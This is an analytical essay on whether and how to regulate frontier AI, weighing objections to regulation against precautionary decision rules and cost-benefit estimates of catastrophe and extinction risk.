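Andreessen says officials under President Biden told him that AI would belong to two or three large companies working closely with the government, and that he shouldn't fund start-ups. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) repeats the story as evidence of an attempted power grab. The story is his own recollection, partly in paraphrase, of meetings with officials he opposed.

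In a better documented case, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a threat to the government's supply chain on 27 February 2026 and barred it from federal contracts. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026) attributes this to Anthropic's refusal to let the government use its models for domestic surveillance and certain autonomous weapons. Anyone who proposes to let an official shut down a model should consider how an administration that wants a model's safeguards removed could use that power.

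But the government did this without any AI safety statute. So leaving AI unregulated doesn't stop the state from abusing its power over AI companies, and a law can limit officials as well as developers. The White House framework itself asks Congress to stop the government from coercing AI providers to change content for partisan reasons. The fear of concentrated power also applies to a company that controls a superintelligence, because voters can't remove its chief executive.

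### The race with China

One argument against regulating AI is that it could cause the United States to lose the AI race to China. "Whoever wins AI wins," Trump said in September 2026 (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). Andreessen had made the argument earlier in *Why AI Will Save the World*, calling Chinese dominance of AI the single greatest risk the technology poses. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed in December 2025, says that American companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win (Federal Register, 2025).

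How much a rule helps China depends on how much it slows American companies. Suppose the United States leads by six months. A company that keeps working while auditors examine its records might lose a few days of that lead, but a one-year halt would leave the United States six months behind. The administration also doesn't treat every requirement as a concession to China. The same order, which mainly targets state laws, tells the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models.

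The argument also assumes that the winner will control the AI it builds. That is reasonable if the main danger is a Chinese government with better weapons and surveillance, but if the main danger is loss of control, the winner may only be the first country to lose control of its AI.

A dangerous race is a reason to seek an agreement as well as a reason to speed up. If each country would rather both slowed down than both raced, but fears being the only one to slow, neither will slow down alone, and both would gain from a deal that each could verify. A July 2026 report, covered by Axios' *First look* (2026), recommends a "verified slowdown" of this kind between the United States and China. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the report, wants companies to disclose everything except their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders can check their work.

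Sacks calls China "very unlikely" to join a global agreement. Excélsior's *Trump afirma que EU se opone a "cualquier forma de regulación estricta"* (2026) reports that Beijing has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization to set rules, and was preparing to establish it in June. But offering to host an organisation is a much smaller step than admitting foreign inspectors, which Washington isn't offering to do either. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that Trump rejected "globalist regulation" in any form in Shenzhen on 19 November.

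Treaties may also fail after countries sign them. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* points out that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and credits American military protection, more than the treaty, with stopping others. Still, President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and today nine do. Slowing the spread of nuclear weapons was very valuable, but slowing the spread of a technology would be less valuable if a single developer could lose control of it.

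### Lives lost to delay

Marc Andreessen wrote in his 2023 manifesto that AI can save lives "if we let it", according to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023). Some of the people most worried about AI agree about the benefits. Amodei has said that AI might cure most cancers, as the Cato Institute's *The AI Future* notes.

The possible loss from delaying AI is large. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, each day's delay in reaching that point would mean about 14,000 more deaths, and a year's delay would mean 5 million. Anyone who justifies a law by multiplying small probabilities by enormous losses has to count these deaths too.

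But delaying a frontier model by a day wouldn't necessarily delay a cure by a day. Doctors would still have to test new drugs on patients, and a specialised medical model might be too small for the law to cover. Disclosure duties might not delay any treatments, but a long halt could delay many, and its supporters have to justify it to patients who would die in the meantime. They can argue that a halt would only postpone cures, whereas extinction would prevent them altogether, but this is persuasive only if the halt makes extinction less likely.

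### The same standard for both dangers

Bate concludes that the greatest risk "may" be fear of AI and the controls it justifies. That is a forecast about institutions that don't yet exist, based on a disputed analogy. A legislator who dismisses loss of control over AI as speculative can't accept Bate's forecast on the same amount of evidence. Likewise, someone who wants to act on the worst plausible outcome of AI has to consider the worst plausible outcome of a government controlling it.

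The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. Putting a number on a forecast doesn't make it less speculative, so anyone who thinks AI's effects can't be predicted should doubt this figure too.

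Regulatory capture and the abuse of state power are the best supported objections to regulation, because both have happened. They count most against licensing and powers to block a model, where an official's decision can ruin one company or enrich another. They are good reasons to require published criteria, quick appeals and an expiry date for these powers, and a legislator who thinks such safeguards would fail has a serious reason to vote against the powers altogether. They are mainly a reason to stop developers from choosing their own auditors, not to reject audits. They give little reason to oppose disclosure, which lets the public watch the regulator as well as the company.

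Every objection applies to a halt, and answering one can strengthen another. An agreement with China would answer the objection that a halt gives China the lead, but somebody would have to inspect data centres in both countries and track advanced chips. That would require more central control over computing than audits or disclosure would, and Thierer and Bate fear central control most.

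## The case for precaution under deep uncertainty

Many opponents of AI legislation want its advocates to show first that the danger is real. Supporters of precaution reject that demand when the possible harm is serious enough, and asbestos is one of their examples. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators disregarded early signs that asbestos caused lung disease because nobody had proved the connection, and by the time scientists did, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Similarly, the danger of losing control of an advanced AI system might not be proved until the disaster happened.

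Scientists have good reason to wait for strong evidence, because a false claim can mislead other researchers for years. But a regulator who waits may leave people exposed to a poison. Toxicologists allow for this by taking a dose that animals tolerate and dividing it by a safety factor, usually 100, to set a limit for people. Nobody has to believe that people are 100 times as sensitive as rats. The limit protects people while regulators wait for better data, and they can revise it later.

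### Weak and strong versions

The precautionary principle is a family of rules. The philosopher Daniel Steel says each version needs three parts: a harm threshold (how bad the possible damage must be), a knowledge threshold (how much evidence of it there must be) and a required response. Two of the versions below come from well-known declarations, and the third is a formulation that the economist Kim Kaivanto calls "super-strong" in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025).

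| Version | Harm threshold | Knowledge threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (Rio Declaration, 1992) | Serious or irreversible damage | A threat, without full scientific certainty | Don't use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Strong (Wingspread Statement, 1998) | Any threat to health or the environment | A threat, even if cause and effect are not fully established | Take precautions, and make whoever proposes the activity bear the burden of proof |
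| Super-strong (2002) | Significant damage | Uncertainty about the damage or its likelihood | Prevent the activity until evidence shows that the damage won't occur |

Under the weak version of the precautionary principle, a senator can't reject an audit bill merely because nobody has proved that AI is dangerous, but she can reject it because it costs too much. Under the strong version, a developer has to show that its model is safe, though not necessarily with absolute proof. This gives the developer a reason to investigate, whereas a company that can sell a product until somebody proves harm may prefer not to look. The super-strong version requires absolute proof, which is more than a criminal court requires and more than any developer of a general-purpose model could provide.

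The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that the weak version is trivial, since everyone already agrees that action doesn't require absolute proof. But Freddie deBoer's demand to see AI's effects first suggests that not everyone agrees. Steel also points out that the weak version restricts how officials make decisions. If a method of analysis can't produce an answer without reliable probabilities, officials can't treat the lack of an answer as a reason to do nothing.

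Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They claim only that the risk isn't zero and that the consequences of delay could be irreversible, not that extinction is likely. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content. Even if courts accepted the duty, the Rio Declaration's wording would leave governments plenty of room to decide which measures are cost-effective, so a country might comply by requiring audits instead of imposing a halt.

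### Choosing without probabilities

Under deep uncertainty, a legislator needs a way to compare policies without knowing the odds. One way is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin, which Matthew Tokson recommends for AI. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with a choice between two gambles. The first gives a person either $100 or a bullet, and the second gives her either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If she has no idea how likely each result is, she should take the second gamble.

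Few people think maximin is right for every decision. Gardiner, who adapts the political philosopher John Rawls, would use it only under four conditions:

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could have unacceptable results.
4. The threat is realistic.

Minimax regret is a rival rule that takes lost benefits into account. The regret of an option is how far it falls short of the best option in hindsight, and the rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

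Suppose a legislator is considering a modest AI law. The law is a small waste if AI proves manageable, but it prevents most of the damage if AI proves unmanageable. The numbers below are invented and measure how good each outcome is for society.

| | AI is manageable | AI is unmanageable | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 800 |
| Law | 95 | −200 | −200 | 5 |

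Under maximin she chooses the law, because −200 is better than −1,000. Under minimax regret she also chooses it, because she might regret an unnecessary law by 5 points but might regret having no law by 800. To use expected value she needs p, the probability that AI is unmanageable:

- No law: 100(1 − p) − 1,000p = 100 − 1,100p
- Law: 95(1 − p) − 200p = 95 − 295p

The law has the higher expected value when 805p is greater than 5, that is, when p is above about 0.6%. She can therefore support the law without deciding whether p is 2% or 40%.

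Now suppose that unregulated AI would bring an enormous benefit if it proved manageable, and that the law would forfeit most of it.

| | AI is manageable | AI is unmanageable | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 800 |
| Law | 100 | −200 | −200 | 900 |

The worst outcomes haven't changed, so under maximin she still chooses the law. Under minimax regret she now rejects it, because the largest regret is 900 with the law and 800 without it. The expected value is 1,000 − 2,000p without the law and 100 − 300p with it, so the law has the higher expected value only when p is above about 53%.

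In both cases, the threshold for p is the regret from an unnecessary law divided by the sum of the two regrets, which is 5/805 in the first and 900/1,700 in the second. Kaivanto interprets weak precaution similarly, by comparing the loss from wrongly blocking an innovation with the loss from wrongly allowing it. In Kaivanto's model, when the science can't distinguish harmful innovations from harmless ones, a regulator should block an innovation if wrongly allowing it has the higher expected loss. This approach gives the downsides of a precaution as much weight as the danger. But an expected loss already includes a probability, so under deep uncertainty the comparison is easy only when one error is far worse than the other.

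### When precaution is costly

*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) examines when governments should use maximin. Sunstein thinks Knightian uncertainty, which decision theorists also call deep uncertainty, is real but rare in its pure form. He connects maximin with his Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, under which governments would take elaborate steps against potentially horrific harms even if nobody could say how likely they were. Under a more modest version, governments would pay somewhat more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe, as homeowners do when they buy insurance.

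He also defends maximin against the charge that it makes sense only for people who are infinitely risk-averse. Critics often give the example of someone who refuses a near-certainty of great wealth because of a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. That refusal would be foolish, but the example assumes known probabilities, and maximin is meant for cases where the probabilities are unknown.

Sunstein himself warns that a society can give up too much by following maximin. A government facing ten possible catastrophes with unknown probabilities could spend everything on the first and have nothing left for an extremely bad harm that has a 90% chance of happening. A precaution can also prevent what he calls "miracles", such as the extraordinary gains in health and wealth that AI might bring. And it can create risks of its own. Halting AI development, for example, might leave a hostile government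 with the most advanced systems, and nobody has a reliable probability for that either.

The second table shows a case where following maximin means losing a miracle. To avoid such losses, Sunstein proposes asking how much worse the worst outcome is than the other bad ones, and what society would lose by avoiding it. Officials can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities. If a new technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a loss of $10 million at worst, maximin would lead them to ban it, even though the possible loss is tiny compared with the possible gain.

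Officials may also know only that a probability lies within some range, such as 1% to 5%. That would be enough to decide both invented cases. The whole range is above 0.6%, so the first law is worthwhile, and below 53%, so the second is not.

Sunstein still concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable against a possible catastrophe, including one from AI, when waiting to learn more would be imprudent. If governments take too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it". That is too relaxed if the unnecessary precaution prevents a miracle. Earlier in the essay, he says that maximin makes most sense when the cautious option avoids a much worse outcome without sacrificing very large gains, and only the first law meets that condition.

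### Precautions that might fail

Maximin can also lead a legislator to reject a sensible precaution. Sven Ove Hansson gives the example of a lake that is dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Adding an iron compound might save it, might be unnecessary, or might do nothing, but it would harm animals that drink the water. The worst result is a dead lake and sick animals, which is possible only if people add the compound, so under maximin they should leave the lake alone. Under minimax regret, with Hansson's values, they should add it, because they would regret losing a lake they could have saved more than harming the animals for nothing.

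The same thing happens to the modest AI law if the legislator admits that it might not work. Suppose AI might be so hard to control that the law makes no difference. The result is then −1,000 without the law and −1,005 with it, because society suffers the catastrophe either way and the law itself leaves it 5 points worse off. Under maximin she must now reject the law to avoid losing those 5 points, even though the law would leave society 800 points better off in another case. Under minimax regret she still chooses it, since her largest regret is 5 with the law and 800 without. Any law that has some drawback and might fail completely has this problem under maximin, so a legislator who followed the rule strictly might adopt very few precautions.

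Both rules also require somebody to list the possible outcomes, and the list may leave out the most important one. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) discusses an argument by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin about choosing between a well-understood option and one that depends heavily on "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of the known risks will make the second option look better than it is. This is a reason for caution about a new kind of AI system, whose makers can't list everything it might do. But Cochrane would answer that most surprises from new technology have been good, and that a worldwide halt would bring surprises too. Audits are much more familiar than a worldwide halt or a superintelligence, so Grant and Quiggin's argument supports audits better than it supports a halt.

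### The ruin argument

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defend a much stricter rule for dangers that could cause ruin, which they define as an outcome nobody can recover from. A gambler who loses everything can no longer play, and the equivalent for a society is something like extinction. Taleb and his colleagues would prohibit any action suspected of risking severe harm to the public unless its proponents could show with near-certainty that it was safe. They limit this rule to extreme cases in which damage could spread through a whole system and be irreversible, and they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local harms.

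Their main argument is that small risks of ruin accumulate. Suppose an action has a one in 10,000 chance of causing ruin, and people take it again and again:

- After 100 times, the chance that ruin has occurred is about 1%.
- After 10,000 times, it is about 63%.
- After 50,000 times, it is about 99.3%.

Someone who considers each action separately may find the risk reasonable every time. Taleb and his co-authors conclude that society should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable. Waiting for evidence does not help, because the first clear evidence of ruin would come too late to prevent it.

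Developers keep training and releasing new models, so legislators should consider the risk from the whole series, not just the small amount the next one adds. The total risk approaches certainty only if the risk from each model doesn't fall fast enough. If the chance of catastrophe were 1% in the first year and halved every year after that, the total would never exceed 2%. Better safeguards could therefore limit the danger without a permanent ban, if they improved quickly enough.

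Taleb and colleagues have a second argument, which doesn't depend on repetition. They measure harm by the amount of destruction and how long it lasts. Ruin lasts forever, so they treat its harm as infinite. Any probability above zero, multiplied by infinite harm, gives infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh.

Unregulated AI might cause extinction, but a halt could also prevent people from developing a defence against another lethal danger, such as an engineered virus. If ruin counts as an infinite loss and each option has even a tiny chance of it, both have an infinite expected loss, so comparing expected losses can't rank them. A legislator could choose the option with the smaller chance of ruin, but would then have to compare probabilities, which treating ruin as an infinite loss was supposed to make unnecessary.

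The argument also depends on identifying the right dangers. Taleb and colleagues used it to call for severe limits on genetically modified crops, but judged the harm from nuclear energy to be comparatively limited. Ten years later, Sunstein wrote that genetically modified crops and nuclear power looked "badly out of date" as examples for this kind of reasoning. This shows how easily someone can use the argument against the wrong technology, though it doesn't refute the argument. An unstoppable superintelligence would fit the definition of ruin better than crops do, but an attack that kills 60 people would not fit it.

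### Does precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein has also argued that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing. If governments must prevent every possible risk to health or safety, they can't permit a new drug that might harm people, and they can't ban it either, because patients might die without it. AI policy has the same problem, because a government that must prevent both extinction and the central control that Roger Bate and Adam Thierer warn about can't halt AI development or let it continue.

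The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that most versions of the precautionary principle apply only to severe harms, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are usually unequal. Past cases such as asbestos support this reply. It is less convincing for a halt to AI development, where people on both sides fear disaster. It is convincing for annual audits, since hardly anyone thinks an audit could cause a catastrophe.

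Steel turns this difference into a requirement of proportionality, which has two parts. A precaution must be consistent, so the version of the principle that recommends it must not also forbid it. It must also be efficient, which means it is the least costly of the consistent precautions. Officials first set a safety target, then use the least demanding standard of evidence that still gives consistent advice.

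For example, a legislator might set the target of preventing AI-assisted attacks that kill more than 50 people, and require action whenever there is a credible account of how a model could help with one. If pre-release audits would meet the target, she should prefer them to a halt because they cost less. If only a halt would meet it, she has to check whether there is an equally credible account of how the halt could cause as much harm. If there is, the halt fails the consistency test, and she needs a higher standard of evidence or a different precaution.

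Every sensible version of the precautionary principle also needs a plausibility threshold. Without one, someone could oppose an AI law by claiming it would provoke an invasion by hostile aliens, and under maximin the legislator would have to take that seriously. Gardiner therefore excludes unrealistic threats. The bioethicist David Resnik asks for scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, such as precedents or a mechanism that fits what people already know.

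Critics reply that this still depends on judgments of probability. Sunstein observes that anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic must know something about how likely it is. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) raises a similar objection to precautions for AI systems that might be sentient. No one can confidently apply the principle to a system without being confident about which side of a probability threshold it is on.

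These objections are correct, but they weaken the argument only somewhat. A legislator can tell that a danger is realistic without knowing whether its chance is 1% or 10%, just as a doctor can recognise a suspicious lump without knowing the odds of cancer. The July attack on Hugging Face shows that one kind of loss of control over AI is realistic. It doesn't show that extinction is, because extinction would require further steps that nobody has observed. People who disagree about those steps will also disagree about whether extinction passes the threshold.

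### Peterson's impossibility results

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that precise versions of the precautionary principle contradict other reasonable rules for making decisions. In one version, people must choose the option less likely to lead to catastrophe, and treat two options as equally good if catastrophe is equally likely under both.

Two policies might each leave a 3% chance of catastrophe. Under the first, there is a 2% chance that a million people die and a 1% chance that a billion die. Under the second, the two chances are reversed. The first is plainly better because the worse disaster is less likely, but this version of the principle rates the policies as equal. It therefore conflicts with the rule that, other things being equal, a policy is better if it makes a worse outcome less likely.

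A defender can escape this result fairly easily by dropping the part about ties and letting other considerations settle them. Peterson's second result concerns a weaker principle that doesn't cover ties. If two policies could lead to equally bad catastrophes but one is substantially more likely to do so, this principle requires people to reject the riskier one. This conflicts with the idea that a large enough benefit can sometimes justify some extra risk.

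Some philosophers replied that Peterson had assumed too much. His proofs require that people can compare the likelihood of any two events and rank any two outcomes, but supporters of precaution say the principle is for cases where nobody can. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that the contradictions remain without those assumptions, so deep uncertainty doesn't rescue the principle. The second result needs only one pair of policies where the riskier one is acceptable despite a substantially greater chance of catastrophe.

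The second result is unsurprising, because the principle forbids a certain kind of trade and the other premise is that at least one such trade is acceptable. But supporters of precaution still have to choose whether they would ever accept such a trade. If they never would, they must prefer a policy with a 1% chance of catastrophe and no other benefits to one with a 2% chance that would also cure most diseases. Taleb might accept that when the catastrophe is extinction. Anyone who finds it too extreme must accept that benefits count against even a catastrophic risk, and explain how to weigh them.

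Stewart suggests one way to do this, by considering expected value first and caution second. A legislator starts with the range of probabilities she considers reasonable. She keeps only the options that have the highest expected value for at least one probability in that range. From these, she picks the one whose lowest expected value across the range is highest.

Suppose the reasonable estimates that AI is unmanageable run from 0.1% to 20%. For the modest law in the first table, the expected values are:

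| | At 0.1% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|
| No law | 98.9 | −120 |
| Law | 94.7 | 36 |

Each option is best at one end of the range, so she keeps both. She then chooses the law because its lowest expected value is 36, compared with −120 without it. For the costly law in the second table, having no law is better throughout the range. Even at 20%, the expected value is 600 without the law and 40 with it, so she discards the law at the first step.

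Her answer can depend heavily on the highest estimate she accepts. If she raised the top of the range to 60%, she would keep the costly law at the first step and choose it at the second, with an expected value of −80 against −200. If she accepted every probability from 0% to 100%, she would make the same choices in these two cases as under maximin. Supporters of precaution therefore still have to argue about whose estimates deserve attention, although they no longer need agreement on a single number.

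### What precaution supports for AI

A proportional version of precaution survives these objections. When there is a credible account of how AI could cause a catastrophe, governments should take affordable measures that would probably reduce the danger, even if nobody can say how likely the catastrophe is. They should also count the benefits a measure would forfeit, and apply the same standard of evidence to the dangers it might create as to the dangers of AI.

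The case for precaution supports disclosure duties, incident reports and independent audits, which impose a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent and can also reveal more about the danger. It also supports a power to block a particular model, with limits and a right of appeal, when officials have credible evidence against the model and no less restrictive measure would be enough. It doesn't require developers to prove that a model is harmless. Whether it supports the limit on capability growth in the SAFE AI Act draft depends on how much benefit would be lost by slowing down.

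A halt is harder to justify by precaution alone. With the invented figures for the ladder of policies, if a legislator's highest credible estimate for the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe was 5%, she would choose disclosure and audits without a halt under Stewart's rule. If her highest credible estimate for extinction was also 5%, and she counted extinction as a thousand times worse, the rule would also favour a halt, provided that the halt made extinction less likely.

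## The case from expected costs and benefits

A legislator who rejects every version of the precautionary principle may still find that an AI law is worth its cost. Governments can decide whether a mountain road needs a guardrail by comparing the price of the rail with the deaths it should prevent. Some economists and philosophers argue that the same kind of calculation already favours doing much more to prevent an AI catastrophe, even if it counts only people alive now.

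### The value of a statistical life

To compare deaths with dollars, officials need a price for reducing the risk of death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average the money would prevent one death. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. It measures what people will pay for a small reduction in risk, so it doesn't justify abandoning a drowning sailor once the search has cost $10 million.

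Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways to estimate the value of a statistical life. Economists can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or study what people already pay for bicycle helmets and smoke alarms and how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. American agencies rely mainly on wage data. For 2021, the Department of Transportation used a value of $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

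A dollar figure based on small risks doesn't extend easily to large ones. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death probably doesn't have the $5 million that the same rate implies for avoiding a 50% chance. Some officials distrust such figures even for familiar dangers. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency said it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of some air pollution rules while it looked for other methods, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026). The agency argued that its earlier comparisons had conveyed too much certainty. But an agency that weighs the cost of a rule against the deaths it prevents is still deciding how much to spend to prevent each death, even if it doesn't publish the number.

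### What a law has to achieve

Suppose a law lowers the chance, over ten years, of a disaster that would kill 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States. The law lowers it by 1 in 10,000. (All these inputs are invented.)

- Expected deaths averted: 340 million × 0.0001 = 34,000
- Value at $10 million a life: $340 billion
- Smallest cut in risk that would justify a $1 billion law: $1 billion ÷ (340 million × $10 million), or about 3 in 10 million

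This calculation doesn't use the overall chance of the disaster. The law lowers that chance by 0.01 percentage points, which is a thousandth of a 10% risk or a tenth of a 0.1% risk, and the benefit is $340 billion in both cases. Two senators whose estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 100 can therefore agree about the law if they agree on how much it would reduce the risk. The overall chance does set an upper limit on that reduction.

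If there is a 30% chance that the law backfires and raises the risk by 1 in 10,000, perhaps because development moves to a country with less careful companies, the expected benefit falls to 0.7 × $340 billion − 0.3 × $340 billion, or $136 billion. If the law is equally likely to help and to backfire, the expected benefit is zero, and the country has wasted $1 billion however terrible the disaster would be. Someone with no idea whether a law would raise or lower the risk can't justify it by pointing to the size of the stakes. So Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that restrictions might backfire is a more serious problem for this argument than their complaint that nobody knows the probability of doom.

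The same prices apply to whatever the law delays. At the earlier figure of about 14,000 cancer deaths for each day's delay, one day costs $140 billion, which more than offsets the $136 billion. To be worthwhile, a halt that delayed treatments for long would therefore have to reduce the risk by much more than 1 in 10,000.

### How much to spend on AI's existential risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) notes that the United States gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) in reduced economic activity to fight Covid-19, which had a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, valuing a life at $10 million implies that each person should be willing to pay $100,000 to remove that chance. That is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000.

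Money can't remove the whole risk, so Jones built a model of how much is worth spending:

1. A typical person divides her income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI.
2. At the end of a period, ten years in the main version, humanity either dies out or survives. This happens only once.
3. The more people spend, the lower the chance of extinction, but each extra dollar achieves less than the one before.
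4. She stops spending when another dollar of safety is worth no more to her than another dollar of consumption.

The best share of income to spend, s, then satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk of extinction, and V is the value of her remaining life divided by a year's consumption. If her life is valued at $10 million and she consumes $56,000 a year, V is about 180. If η is 0.01 and δ is 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so she should spend about 1.8% of her income.

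This calculation is rough, because η and δ both change as spending rises. In the full model, Jones assumes a 1% chance of extinction if nobody spends anything. He also assumes that spending cannot remove half of that risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also varies the assumptions one at a time.

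| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Main version | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Extinction risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Value of a life is $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count too, as many as are alive today | 29.5% |

In 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values, including extinction risks from 0% to 2%, the best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1%, or roughly $290 billion a year, in about two-thirds of the simulations, and zero in a third of them. Spending nothing is best when the risk is small and money does little to reduce it. Under the main version's other assumptions, this is the case when the ten-year risk of extinction is below about 0.25%.

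The model is weakest on how effective the spending would be. Nobody has measured how much extinction risk a billion dollars of safety research removes, and drawing the figure at random doesn't replace that evidence. Each simulation also finds the best amount to spend for someone who knows all the values. A government that doesn't know them has to pick one amount, and the average of the ideal amounts may not be the best choice. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he can't say exactly what the right number is.

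In the model, safety spending also never increases the danger, but some real safety research might, for instance by making AI more useful and so speeding up its development. The model also assumes that AI will be developed, so it can't show whether a halt would be worthwhile. In an earlier paper, Jones found that people should accept relatively large risks from AI if it would also help them live longer. He argues that AI companies impose risks on everyone else and asks whether governments should tax the chips these companies use and spend the revenue on safety research, though he doesn't recommend a particular law.

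### What governments should pay

Shulman and Thornley apply the US government's cost-benefit methods to a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people.

1. The package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years.
2. They assume it would cut the chance of a global catastrophe in that time by at least 0.1 percentage points.
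3. A catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points. Among 330 million Americans, that is 181,500 expected lives.
4. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Transportation Department's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. Agencies count a benefit for less the later it arrives. At 7% a year for ten years, the highest rate they normally use, $1.27 trillion shrinks to $646 billion.

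The package's expected benefits exceed its cost by almost $250 billion. About 80% of the benefits, or about $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive, and that share alone is more than the cost.

Most of these inputs are cautious, but the second is a judgement that Shulman and Thornley admit they lack the space to defend fully. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They think five in a thousand is more realistic. A reader who thinks the figure is closer to one in 10,000 would reject the package, because the benefit would be only about $65 billion.

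The package also contains little about AI. Most of the money would go to pandemic measures, such as vaccines and monitoring waste water for new germs, which Shulman and Thornley argue would be worthwhile even if they only prevented outbreaks as bad as Covid-19. Up to $10 billion would go to research on AI safety and governance. By the same arithmetic, that research would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1.5 in 100,000. This is a modest requirement if the danger is anywhere near as large as they think, but meeting it would justify funding research, which hardly anyone opposes, and wouldn't settle whether to license developers.

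Shulman and Thornley leave out future generations on purpose. If losing all later generations would be overwhelmingly bad, a government should impose extreme burdens on living people to make extinction even slightly less likely, and voters would never accept that. Under cost-benefit analysis, spending stops when the next measure costs more than people would pay for their own safety. They think spending up to that point would still achieve most of the reduction in existential risk that a government devoted to the far future could.

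### When the probabilities are missing

Federal agencies weigh the costs and benefits of major rules under Circular A-4, a set of instructions from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). When nobody can say how likely the outcomes are, the 2003 version allows an agency to describe several plausible scenarios and advises it to consider doing more research before making the rule. In *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, the legal scholar Daniel Farber (2022) complains that the circular doesn't explain how to construct the scenarios or what to do with them afterwards.

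One method he recommends is a weighted average of the best and worst plausible cases. Suppose one model predicts $1 billion of harm from a new technology and another predicts $10 billion, and nobody knows which is right. An official who gives the worst case a weight of 30% gets 0.3 × $10 billion + 0.7 × $1 billion = $3.7 billion, so she would reject a $4 billion measure that prevented the harm. With a weight of 40% she gets $4.6 billion and would accept it. If she gave the worst case all the weight, she would be following the maximin rule.

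Farber likes this method because officials who answer to voters choose the weight, and so decide how pessimistic to be, whereas experts might hide that choice in a technical model. But the arithmetic is the same as if the officials had given the worse model a 30% or 40% chance of being right. People who couldn't agree on a probability probably won't agree on a weight either, although a weight may be easier to compromise on.

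He also describes robust decision making, a technique from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Analysts run a computer model under hundreds or thousands of assumptions and look for policies that do reasonably well in most of them. Then they find the assumptions under which those policies fail, redesign the policies and repeat the process. This suits problems such as climate change, where scientists have models to run. There is no comparable model of how an audit requirement would affect the chance of losing control of an AI system, so analysts would have to invent much more of the model themselves.

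Analysts can't assign probabilities to AI disasters that nobody has imagined, so *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters separately estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. The US government already asks insurers to do part of this for terrorism. In one exercise, insurers had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. But they were asked to assume that the bomb had gone off. Estimating the damage from a given bomb is much easier than estimating the chance of one, and in the case of AI, people disagree about the chance.

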